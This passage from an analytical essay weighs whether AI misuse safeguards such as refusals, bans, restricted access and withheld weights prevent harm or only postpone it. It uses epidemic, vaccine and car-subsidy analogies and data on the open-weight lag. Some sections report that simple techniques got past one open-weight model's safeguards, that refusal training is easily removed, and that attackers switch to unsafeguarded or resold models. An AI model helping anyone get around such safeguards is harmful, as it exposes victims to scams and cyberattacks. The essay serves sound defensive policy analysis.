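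In the model, delaying infections made outcomes worse in Indonesia. Closing schools there prevented a large wave in 2020, which left most people without immunity. The more severe Delta variant then caused a large wave in the second half of 2021. That wave might not have happened with schools open, because more people would have caught the earlier strain. The closures reduced total infections but increased deaths, because more of the infections were with Delta. They also raised peak pressure on hospitals by an estimated 19%.

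In Morocco, by contrast, closures prevented a first wave that alone would have killed more people than the country's whole epidemic did by the end of 2022. The closures postponed some infections rather than preventing them, but later deaths never offset the deaths prevented, probably in part because of vaccination.

The simple delay formula assumes that harm stays the same when it is postponed. In Indonesia the postponed harm was worse, so a measure that only postponed infections could increase the final number of deaths. An evaluator looking at Indonesia and Morocco at the end of 2020 would have seen that both had prevented a large wave. The death counts at that date could not have shown which country would lose the benefit, because Delta had not yet spread widely.

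For the UK, Ragonnet and colleagues agree with Rice and colleagues about the direction of the effect and the reason for it. Closures reduced infections overall but may have increased them among people over 50. However, adding closures to the other restrictions raised total deaths by 36% in the Imperial College model, while Ragonnet and colleagues estimate a 7% increase from the closures that actually took place. The two studies address somewhat different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller effect when renewed restrictions and vaccines replace an uncontrolled second wave.

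Ragonnet and colleagues still had to estimate an epidemic that never happened. If schools had stayed open and hospitals had filled up, many people would probably have stayed at home without being told to. The model doesn't fully account for this behavior, so it could overstate the waves that closures prevented and the immunity those waves would have produced.

### A malaria vaccine after seven years

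In a randomised trial, the baseline doesn't have to come from a model, because the control group shows what happens without the treatment for as long as the trial lasts. *Seven-Year Efficacy of RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine among Young African Children* (Olotu, Fegan and colleagues, 2016) followed 447 children in Kilifi, Kenya. The children were 5 to 17 months old when they received three doses of either the malaria vaccine RTS,S or, as a control, a rabies vaccine. Field workers checked them every week for clinical malaria, defined as a fever with more than a set number of parasites in the blood.

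Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduced the rate of malaria, so a negative number means more malaria among vaccinated children. It was 35.9% in the first year and 4.4% over all seven years, with a 95% confidence interval from −17.0% to 21.9%. The researchers also split the children by how common malaria was within a kilometre of their homes. The efficacy in each year was as follows.

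| Year | All children | Lower exposure | Higher exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35.9% | 56.7% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 24.0% | −4.2% |
| 5 | −27.6% | 15.3% | −43.5% |
| 6 | −13.9% | 11.1% | −34.3% |
| 7 | 3.6% | 22.2% | −6.7% |

Where exposure was lower, the vaccine kept preventing cases, and by the end of follow-up it had prevented an estimated 718 per 1,000 vaccinated children, counting repeat cases in the same child. Vaccinated children with higher exposure had more malaria than the others from the fourth year on. This rebound outweighed the early benefit, leaving an estimated 141 extra cases per 1,000 children.

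The likely reason is that vaccinated children built up natural resistance more slowly. Children gradually become resistant to the blood-stage parasites that make them ill, but only through exposure to them. RTS,S attacks the parasite in the form that mosquitoes inject, before it reaches the blood, so vaccinated children had less of this exposure. When the vaccine's protection faded, they were more vulnerable than unvaccinated children of the same age. In places with little malaria, neither group builds up much resistance, so the gap between them was smaller.

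The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Only 312 children completed the trial, and the researchers hadn't planned the split by exposure in advance. The estimate of 141 extra cases has a confidence interval from 1,210 extra cases to 906 fewer. But efficacy declined significantly over time, and faster where exposure was higher. *Malaria Transmission Intensity and Parasitemia during the Three-Dose RTS,S/AS01 Vaccination Series* also suggests that delayed or rebound malaria may largely explain the vaccine's lower efficacy in areas with more transmission.

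Later research made the vaccine look less disappointing than the seven-year result alone did, partly because health workers began giving more doses. In a much larger trial that Olotu and colleagues cite, efficacy over a median of four years was 28% with three doses and 36% with a fourth. *Sustained efficacy of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine over 50 months of follow-up* reports a trial of further boosters in Ghana and Kenya. Over 50 months, efficacy against clinical malaria was 18% in children who had one booster and 39% in those who had full-dose boosters every year. The seven-year trial measured how protection fades without boosters, much as the Imperial College simulations showed the effect of not reimposing restrictions.

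The conclusion also depends on which outcome researchers count. The review *Malaria vaccines* describes an earlier trial in Mozambique in which vaccine efficacy after 18 months was 35% against all malaria and 49% against severe malaria. Another review, *Malaria vaccine efficacy, safety, and community perception in Africa*, describes a long follow-up by Tinto and colleagues in which severe cases fell over time even though clinical malaria rebounded among children aged five to seven. Much of the benefit would therefore seem to disappear if an evaluator counted every case of malaria, but not if they counted only severe cases.

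The Kilifi trial had only 15 severe cases, too few to be conclusive, but all 10 in the control group occurred within the first 2.7 years and all 5 in the vaccinated group occurred later. Malaria kills mostly very young children, so postponing an infection by a few years can prevent a death even if the child has as many infections in total.

In October 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a four-dose schedule of RTS,S for children in places with moderate to high malaria transmission. It later reported the results of a pilot programme in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, in which some areas introduced the vaccine before others. Among children young enough to be eligible, deaths from all causes except injury were 13% lower in the areas that introduced it first. Someone who knew only the seven-year figure of 4.4% would probably not have expected this, but the two results are compatible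 because the programme used a different schedule and counted deaths instead of fevers.

### Cars bought a few months early

The benefit of a policy can also disappear because people only did something earlier than planned. In the summer of 2009, the US government's Cash for Clunkers programme paid people up to $4,500 to trade in old, inefficient cars for new ones. In *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (2012), Atif Mian and Amir Sufi estimated that the programme led to about 360,000 extra car purchases in July and August. By March 2010, seven months after it ended, lower sales had almost completely reversed this increase, because most of the extra buyers would have bought a car within months anyway.

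National sales figures alone could not have shown this clearly, because the country was coming out of a severe recession. A fall in sales that autumn might have had nothing to do with the subsidy, and a recovery might have hidden the fall. Mian and Sufi compared cities that differed widely in how many cars qualified for the subsidy, which they measured using data from the summer of 2008, before the programme existed.

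If the subsidy caused the summer jump in sales, the jump should have been larger in cities with more qualifying cars, and it was. Those cities bought fewer cars than the others in the following months. A national change in interest rates or consumer confidence would have affected both groups of cities, so it can't easily explain why sales rose and then fell more sharply in one group. The gap between the two groups' cumulative sales rose quickly and then fell back almost to zero.

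Comparing cities shows how much more the subsidy affected car sales in some places than in others. The national total of 360,000 also assumes that cities with very few qualifying cars show roughly what would have happened without the programme. If the subsidy changed sales there too, for example by raising car prices across the country, the national estimate would be inaccurate.

The programme may still have been useful despite the reversal. Its purpose was to increase spending during a recession, and moving purchases forward by a few months could have helped with that. Mian and Sufi looked for such benefits but found no evidence of higher employment in cities with more qualifying cars.

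### What carries over to AI misuse

The comparison with epidemics is limited because misuse need not make its victims immune, as infection does. When restrictions prevent an infection, they leave one more person for the disease to infect later. But someone who loses money to an AI-written scam in March can lose more in June, so stopping the March scam doesn't create an extra victim for June.

Evain and Loeb's advice about timing therefore doesn't carry over either. Restrictions do more good near the peak of an epidemic because they work alongside the immunity that infections have built up. Where misuse leaves no such protection, there is no similar reason to delay a safeguard until misuse is common, and waiting would allow more harm.

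Some kinds of misuse are closer to an epidemic. An attack on a software flaw often prompts the vendor to release a fix, which users then install. If an access restriction prevents the early attacks and nobody looks for the flaw in the meantime, users' computers will still be vulnerable when attackers get another capable model. As with the children in Kilifi, early protection would have delayed the experience that makes later attacks less harmful. Unlike the children, defenders can also learn from attacks on others, or find the flaw by testing their own systems.

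An evaluator of an AI safeguard should therefore ask what limited supply, if any, the harm uses up. For a software flaw, the number of unpatched computers plays a similar role to the share of susceptible people in the SIR model. If incidents have fallen by half but almost every computer is still unpatched, much of the harm avoided so far could still occur.

The car buyers, like attackers but unlike a virus, chose when to act. A criminal who plans to break into one particular company may wait for a better tool, as a household might buy in August the car it had planned to buy in December. But a group that runs scams every day is limited by its staff and time as well as its tools, so it could make up for lost months only by working faster than it otherwise would have.

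Forecasts of misuse face the same difficulty as the school closure simulations. A forecast that assumes developers and defenders will do nothing once attackers find a substitute for a restricted model will probably predict too large a rebound. But the substitute may also be more capable than the model the attackers lost, in which case the postponed attacks could do more damage, as postponed infections did in Indonesia. A forecast also has to include defences that may arrive during the delay, which would reduce the damage.

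Mian and Sufi's method is promising for AI misuse, because safeguards also affect some places more than others. If one provider's model were the main tool for scams in certain languages, an evaluator could compare losses among speakers of those languages with losses elsewhere, before and after the provider tightened its rules. But scammers who lose their tool for one language may start targeting speakers of another. Losses would then rise in the comparison group, and the safeguard would look more effective than it was. This is less of a problem with car subsidies, because a subsidy for buyers in one city does little to reduce sales in another.

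## How long AI misuse safeguards hold harm back

An evaluator who has only early data can't see whether the gap between the curves will close, but they can find out what attackers lost because of a safeguard and how soon they could replace what they lost. If a replacement is available the same day, the harm moves to another provider with almost no delay. If a replacement takes months to appear, the safeguard postpones the harm. If it never appears, or appears too late to be useful, the safeguard prevents the harm. The same safeguard can have all of these effects, each on different attackers.

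Harm is easy to miss when it moves to another AI model. Suppose OpenAI bans a scammer, who signs up with another company the next morning. OpenAI then has one fewer scammer on its records, but the victims lose almost as much as before. In a comment on Anthropic's threat reports, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. An evaluator therefore needs to count harm from all models, or at least estimate how much has moved elsewhere.

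### Safeguards on hosted models

A refusal or a classifier blocks a request, but the person can still ask another model. The safeguard's effect on that person ends when they find a capable model that will answer. It can also end when someone discovers a general weakness in the safeguard, although the developer may then repair the weakness.

How soon people find an alternative depends on the least protected capable model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in this comparison. But even if GLM-5.3's safeguards are much better than they found,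 many people whom Claude refuses can still use another model.

An account ban holds a person back only until they open another account, buy access from someone else or change provider. None of these requires waiting for new technology, so bans probably cause the shortest delays. The delays may be longer when companies share what they know, as OpenAI did about the Cambodian scam network, because several providers can then ban the same people.

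Restricted access keeps a capability from everyone the developer hasn't approved, including people whose plans nobody has detected. The restriction can end early if an outsider gets in through an approved organisation. The news site SOFX (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access, through a third-party vendor, to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders in April 2026. Such access would end the restriction for one group, and the developer can usually cut it off.

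All of these safeguards depend on the developer withholding the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge. If a thief published them, the developer would permanently lose control of the model, because nobody can recall the copies. Attackers could also avoid the safeguards without a theft if another developer published the weights of an equally capable model.

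Such a release weakens all of these safeguards at once. A developer that combines classifiers, bans, restricted access and private weights doesn't get four delays in a row. For someone determined to continue, the delay is roughly

d = min(T₁, T₂, T₃) + s

Here T₁ is the time until another company's hosted model will do the job, T₂ is the time until leaked or resold access is available, and T₃ is the time until somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. The last term, s, is how long the attacker takes to notice the alternative and start using it. For attackers who switch at once, the delay is at most T₃. For those who never switch, s is infinite and the safeguard prevents the harm they would do.

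### Safeguards in open weights and outside the model

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. Its testers met few refusals from recent open-weight models, and those barely slowed them down. The protection also ends for everyone at about the same time, because one skilled person can modify a model and share it with people who couldn't have modified it themselves. An evaluator should therefore estimate how long the first skilled person will take to remove the safeguard, rather than how long the average user would take.

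Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work for longer, since the model never learns it. The protection lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material or publishes an equally capable model that learned it from the start.

Defences outside the model don't depend on which model the attacker uses. A patch that closes a flaw will still block attacks on that flaw after a more capable open-weight model comes out. It can stop working for other reasons, such as a later update that brings the flaw back. Attackers can also look for a different flaw, or for a victim who hasn't installed the patch. How much harm a patch avoids depends on how much scarcer or less profitable these alternatives are than the original target. Patching the last easy way into a system may avoid much more harm than patching one of two similar flaws, which may avoid very little.

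Screening DNA orders works in a similar way. Some biological weapons would require DNA that most people can't make, so the companies that produce it can check both the sequence and the customer. A better AI model might give a would-be attacker better instructions, but they would still need the material. Screening remains effective as long as nearly all suppliers do it and few people can make DNA without a supplier. An attacker could get around it by ordering from a company that doesn't screen, just as they could get around a model's safeguards by using a capable model without them.

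### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Safeguards on hosted models restrict misuse of abilities that other developers will probably soon match at a lower price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

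One of these benchmarks is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. An access restriction is therefore likely to be in force while the price of matching the restricted model is falling fastest.

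*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. It also cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

These rates give a rough waiting time for attackers limited only by money. If the price falls f-fold a year and a capability costs k times what an attacker can pay, the attacker must wait ln(k)/ln(f) years. When the capability costs 100 times too much, the wait is just under two years if the price falls 13-fold a year and almost three if it falls 5-fold.

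Benchmark prices are only a rough guide to the cost of an attack, which also involves failed attempts and human work. AISI's tests give a closer estimate. A full-length attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. A price of $85 would deter few criminals from a single attempt, but price matters more to a group planning a thousand attempts, which would cost $85,000 with the Claude models and about $1,200 with V4-Pro.

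The hardware that attackers need also becomes easier to get. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. This matters most to people who want to avoid every provider, including server rental companies. The largest open-weight models are still far too big to run at home.

### The open-weight lag

The *open-weight lag* is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a freely downloadable model of similar ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

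The lower end of the new estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

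The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos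 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

In late July, a repeat of those jumps still seemed some way off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

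By September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build them from start to finish without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's weights about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

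GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that would be before Mythos Preview came out. A model can catch up at writing exploits while remaining behind at other parts of an attack, so the lag an evaluator should use depends on which ability the safeguard was protecting.

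The latest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. On three new cyber ranges with stronger security, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held" since July.

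Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in July, but three months later K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models of June. An evaluator who used Kimi K3's July results to forecast a long delay would have been wrong by autumn.

The choice of release date also matters for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot offered the model on its own service in October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it lagged Mythos 5 by about four months if we count to the hosted version and five if we count to the weights. Moonshot could have refused harmful requests on its service before the weights came out, but according to Faisal, the model refused nothing in AISI's tests, so for many attackers the wait probably ended in October.

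Lags for general ability are similar. Epoch AI finds that the lag on its overall index of model capability has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields. In biology, for example, the lag could be much longer for dangerous knowledge, because a developer may remove it from an open-weight model that otherwise matches the best closed ones.

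### How the lag appears in incident data

Suppose harm under the baseline doubles every six months because AI models keep improving. Suppose also that developers safeguard every new closed model perfectly, that open-weight models trail closed ones by d months, and that attackers use the best open-weight model as soon as it is available. Attackers then get each new ability d months later, so the curve of cumulative harm shifts right by d months. By the formula for a pure delay, the apparent reduction in harm is 1 − 2^(−d/6).

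The safeguards seem to have cut cumulative incidents by 37% with a lag of 4 months and by 55% with a lag of 7 months. The middle column below gives this case, in which all the incidents still happen eventually. The right-hand column assumes that people who would have caused 20% of the harm give up for good when the safeguards stop them.

| Lag | Apparent reduction if everyone switches | Apparent reduction if 20% of harm never returns |
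|---|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 37% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 60% |
| 7 months | 55% | 64% |
| 10 months | 69% | 75% |
| Final total, any lag | 0% | 20% |

A 50% reduction at the snapshot could come from a six-month lag with no lasting benefit, or from a four-month lag with a lasting benefit of 20%. An evaluator needs a separate estimate of the lag to tell these apart, and providing that estimate is the main practical use of studies like AISI's.

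The apparent reduction also depends on the lag. It would have been 50% to 69% with the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. It then fell to 37% to 55% because open-weight models were catching up faster, although no developer had weakened a safeguard. While the lag shrinks, harm under the safeguards grows faster than the baseline, so someone watching only the incident counts could easily conclude that the safeguards were failing.

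In Commey's model of withheld access, 39% of the capability gap remained after one year. If the average wait were five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, about 11% would remain.

The six-month doubling time is an assumption. Published reports of AI attacks imply a doubling time of just under eight months, which would make the apparent reduction roughly 29% to 46%. The calculation also leaves out whatever defenders do with the extra months, which could prevent some of the postponed harm.

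### Who switches and who gives up

Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm safeguards prevent permanently rather than delay, but it is probably more than zero. Some people try a harmful request out of curiosity or anger and lose interest when a model refuses. Others don't know which models would help them or how to set one up. Some harm is also only possible before a certain date. If an influence operation loses its accounts two weeks before an election and needs a month to rebuild, it survives but can't influence voters in those last two weeks.

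The evaluator has to weigh people who give up misuse after a ban by the harm they would have done. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people and 800 of them never return to misuse anywhere. If those 800 would have caused only a tenth of the group's harm, the lasting reduction is 10%. I expect the most harmful users to be among the most persistent, since organised criminals earn their living from misuse and can pay someone to set up a new tool.

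According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic found evidence that AI lets attackers with little skill work at the level of much more capable ones. If so, people who depend heavily on one model could account for a large share of the harm, and cutting off their access might prevent more of it.

The evidence on switching mostly suggests that serious attackers find alternatives. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its assessment of the AI cyber threat to 2027, judged that only highly capable states could soon use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations, and that most other threat groups were almost certain to focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Resold access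 let some attackers avoid waiting for an open-weight model.

This account shows that attackers use the alternatives, but not how many had first lost access to a safeguarded model. Some may have chosen open models from the start because they were cheaper. The rise began at about the time GLM-5.3 became available, as one would expect if attackers had been waiting for such a model, but many other things changed that autumn.

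Blanco reports evidence on the other side from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. It does suggest that a dangerous capability doesn't lead to visible disasters as soon as anyone can download it. But a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators trace it, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore equally consistent with a long switching time and a lasting reduction.

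Tracking banned groups across providers would give better evidence. If companies shared enough information to recognise groups that others had banned, they could record how many reappeared, how long each took to return and how active it was afterwards. They would still miss groups that moved to open-weight models on their own machines, so the share that seemed to have given up would be an upper limit on the share that actually had.

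## What a delay is worth

In the invented example, measure A delays incidents by six months but ends with 1,000 of them, the same as the baseline. The delay is worthless only if an incident in December does as much harm as it would have done in June. It has value if defences improve before the harm arrives, if later harm matters less than earlier harm, or if a slower pace helps responders keep up.

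### Better defences by the time the harm arrives

Suppose defenders use the delay well, and the harm still to come shrinks by a share q for each month that attackers have to wait. Measure A delays everything by six months, so its final total becomes

1000 × (1 − q)⁶

If q is about 5.8% a month, measure A's total is 700, the same as for measure B, which prevents 30% of incidents. To match measure C's total of 600, q would have to be about 8.2% a month. The table also gives totals for delays of four and seven months, the low and high ends of AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag.

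| Monthly reduction, q | 4-month delay | 6-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 922 | 886 | 868 |
| 5.77% | 788 | 700 | 660 |
| 10% | 656 | 531 | 478 |

Ordinary maintenance counts towards q, because a postponed attack meets defences that have had six more months of it. Improvements that defenders make only in response to attacks don't count, since the delay postpones those too. q can be negative. In the earlier version of measure A where organisations neglected their defences and total harm rose by 10%, q was about −1.6% a month.

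A constant q is a simplification. Defenders may fix the easiest problems first, so the early months of a delay could be worth more than the later ones. Or most of the benefit may come at once, as it did when vaccines arrived during the pandemic.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defenders' options into three groups, using the example of criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through training. Remedy limits the damage after a success, for example by planting false documents among the real ones. An evaluator who counts only successful intrusions would miss the benefit of remedies, which reduce the damage from each intrusion but not the number of intrusions.

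Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release their strongest systems in stages to give society time for this work. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known, so a delay of a few months may be too short for any measure that needs a new law.

Early incident counts are very weak evidence about q. By month 12, measure A has allowed 15 incidents if q is zero and about 11 if q is 5.8%, although the delay will eventually prevent no incidents in the first case and 300 in the second. An evaluator at that date would learn more about q by studying the defences.

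### How much discounting adds

Economists often count a future cost for less than the same cost today, partly because money set aside now earns interest before anyone has to pay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss that comes six months later counts for 1.03^(−0.5), or 98.5%, as much. Delaying all 1,000 incidents by six months is therefore worth about as much as preventing 15 of them. Measure C, which brings harm forward by three months, loses the equivalent of about four incidents. Discounting doesn't change the order of the three measures.

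A higher rate makes the delay worth more. Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.35 a year with continuous compounding, which would make a six-month delay worth 16% of the total. The rate would have to be about 104% a year for the delay alone to match measure B.

Someone may want a rate that high because a patch or a new law could arrive first and prevent the harm. That possibility is a good reason to value a delay, but q already includes it, so raising the discount rate as well counts the same benefit twice.

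Interest on savings is also not an obvious reason to count a death next year for less than a death today. Some evaluators will therefore want to discount financial losses but not deaths. For a delay of a few months, a 3% discount rate gives nearly the same result as no discounting.

### When a delay slows the pace

A pure delay postpones harm but doesn't slow its pace. In the invented example, incidents peak at about 58 a month under the baseline, and measure A moves that peak six months later without lowering it. The peak falls only if some attackers wait longer than others. If half of them waited six months and the rest didn't wait, the peak would be about 51 a month.

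A restriction can also raise the peak number of incidents per month. Suppose it stops every attack from month 21 to month 27, and attackers then carry out all the postponed attacks within a month. Responders would face about 380 incidents that month, 333 of them postponed and 49 that would have happened anyway. Releasing an open-weight model could have a similar effect, because everyone can download it on the same day. Attackers have limited staff and time, so they would probably spread the postponed attacks out, but a delay won't necessarily make responders' work easier.

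Overload matters because each incident does more damage when nobody is free to deal with it. Software defenders are already overloaded. In June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck said that vulnerability reports were overwhelming companies' security response teams and open-source maintainers. Most of these reports come from people who are trying to help, so keeping a model from attackers relieves the people who fix flaws only if it also slows the flow of reports.

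### Whether to restrict a capability or adapt to it

One dispute over AI policy is mainly about how much to rely on q. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for permanently keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments do with enriched uranium. This policy, which they call nonproliferation, would involve tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights from theft, and safeguarding publicly available models. They don't propose keeping AI from rival superpowers, which they think would be impractical.

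Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on the advantages that attackers have. Developing a treatment for an engineered virus takes much longer than releasing the virus. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unpatched for years or even decades, because the systems must run without interruption or the company that wrote the software has closed. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a technology should spread widely where defenders have the advantage, and note that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is more resilient.

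Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees with much of this account of the danger but thinks permanent restriction would fail. Her argument depends on the difference between the most advanced AI at any given time and AI at a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But a terrorist needs only a model with enough ability to carry out a particular attack, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly.

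Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

Toner would instead treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, governments could help infrastructure companies rework their security, and security firms could build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software. Preparations against biological attacks could include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Toner offers these as illustrations and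 says she is not an expert in either field.

She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the window, such as keeping new models private for months or years. Better forecasting would lengthen it too, because defenders could start before anyone has built the dangerous model. Forecasting doesn't delay attackers, so an evaluator who measures only the attackers' delay will underestimate how long defenders had.

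Toner concedes that the window may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies might find their security extremely hard to overhaul. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

The final total in the formula depends on both q and the length of the delay. Hendrycks and colleagues expect q to be very low where the harm could be worst. If q were 0.5% a month, a six-month delay would prevent only 3% of the harm, and preventing 30% would take a delay of almost six years. Toner expects that nobody could hold back a fixed capability for that long, so the improvement has to be faster. They could both be right, and then neither strategy would prevent much of the harm. The value of a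 delay may also differ between targets, since a browser company can fix a flaw in days and a water company may not be able to.

The fall in AI prices and the short open-weight lag support Toner's view of how long restrictions can last, at least for cyber capabilities, but they don't show that defenders will use the time well. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think restrictions buy a few months at most. They are more hopeful about defence, and point out that automated tools have for years outperformed people at finding software flaws. Attackers could download these tools freely, but defenders made them a standard part of testing. They also acknowledge a less encouraging example from the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites before defences caught up.

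They also see a danger in depending on restrictions. If governments neglect other defences and a breakthrough then makes capable models cheap to train, the damage will be greater than if society had prepared. They worry that such neglect is likely, because restricting a few AI companies is politically easier than improving security at thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies.

### Whether defenders are ready first

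A restriction usually keeps a model from many defenders as well as attackers. Commey compares how long each group takes to find a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of well-resourced attackers would have a substitute after one year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders, so the restriction would have delayed the defenders more.

This doesn't mean the developer should release the model to everyone. Attackers with little skill or money may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so a public release would help them most. Commey therefore also considers giving selected defenders the model first and releasing it publicly later. Early access protects people only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

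Let m be the rate at which defenders put protections in place, s the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and T the length of the window, all measured in years. If both rates are constant, the probability that neither side has finished by time t is e^(−mt) × e^(−st). The probability that the defenders then finish in the next short interval dt is m dt. Adding up these probabilities from the start of the window to its end gives the chance that defenders are ready first:

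∫₀ᵀ m e^(−(m+s)t) dt = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)T))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the defenders' chance of winning if the window never closes. The other factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose m = 0.5, so that defenders take two years on average, and s = 4, so that attackers take three months. The defenders' chance of being ready first is about 11%, whether the window is one year or unlimited. With Commey's baseline rates, m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, defenders take about five months on average and have a 70% chance of being ready first in a one-year window. The table shows the effect of changing one of the baseline inputs.

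| Case | m | s | Window | Defenders ready first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| Window twice as long | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 years | 72% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 84% |
| Attackers wait 5.5 months on average | 2.5 | 2.18 | 1 year | 53% |

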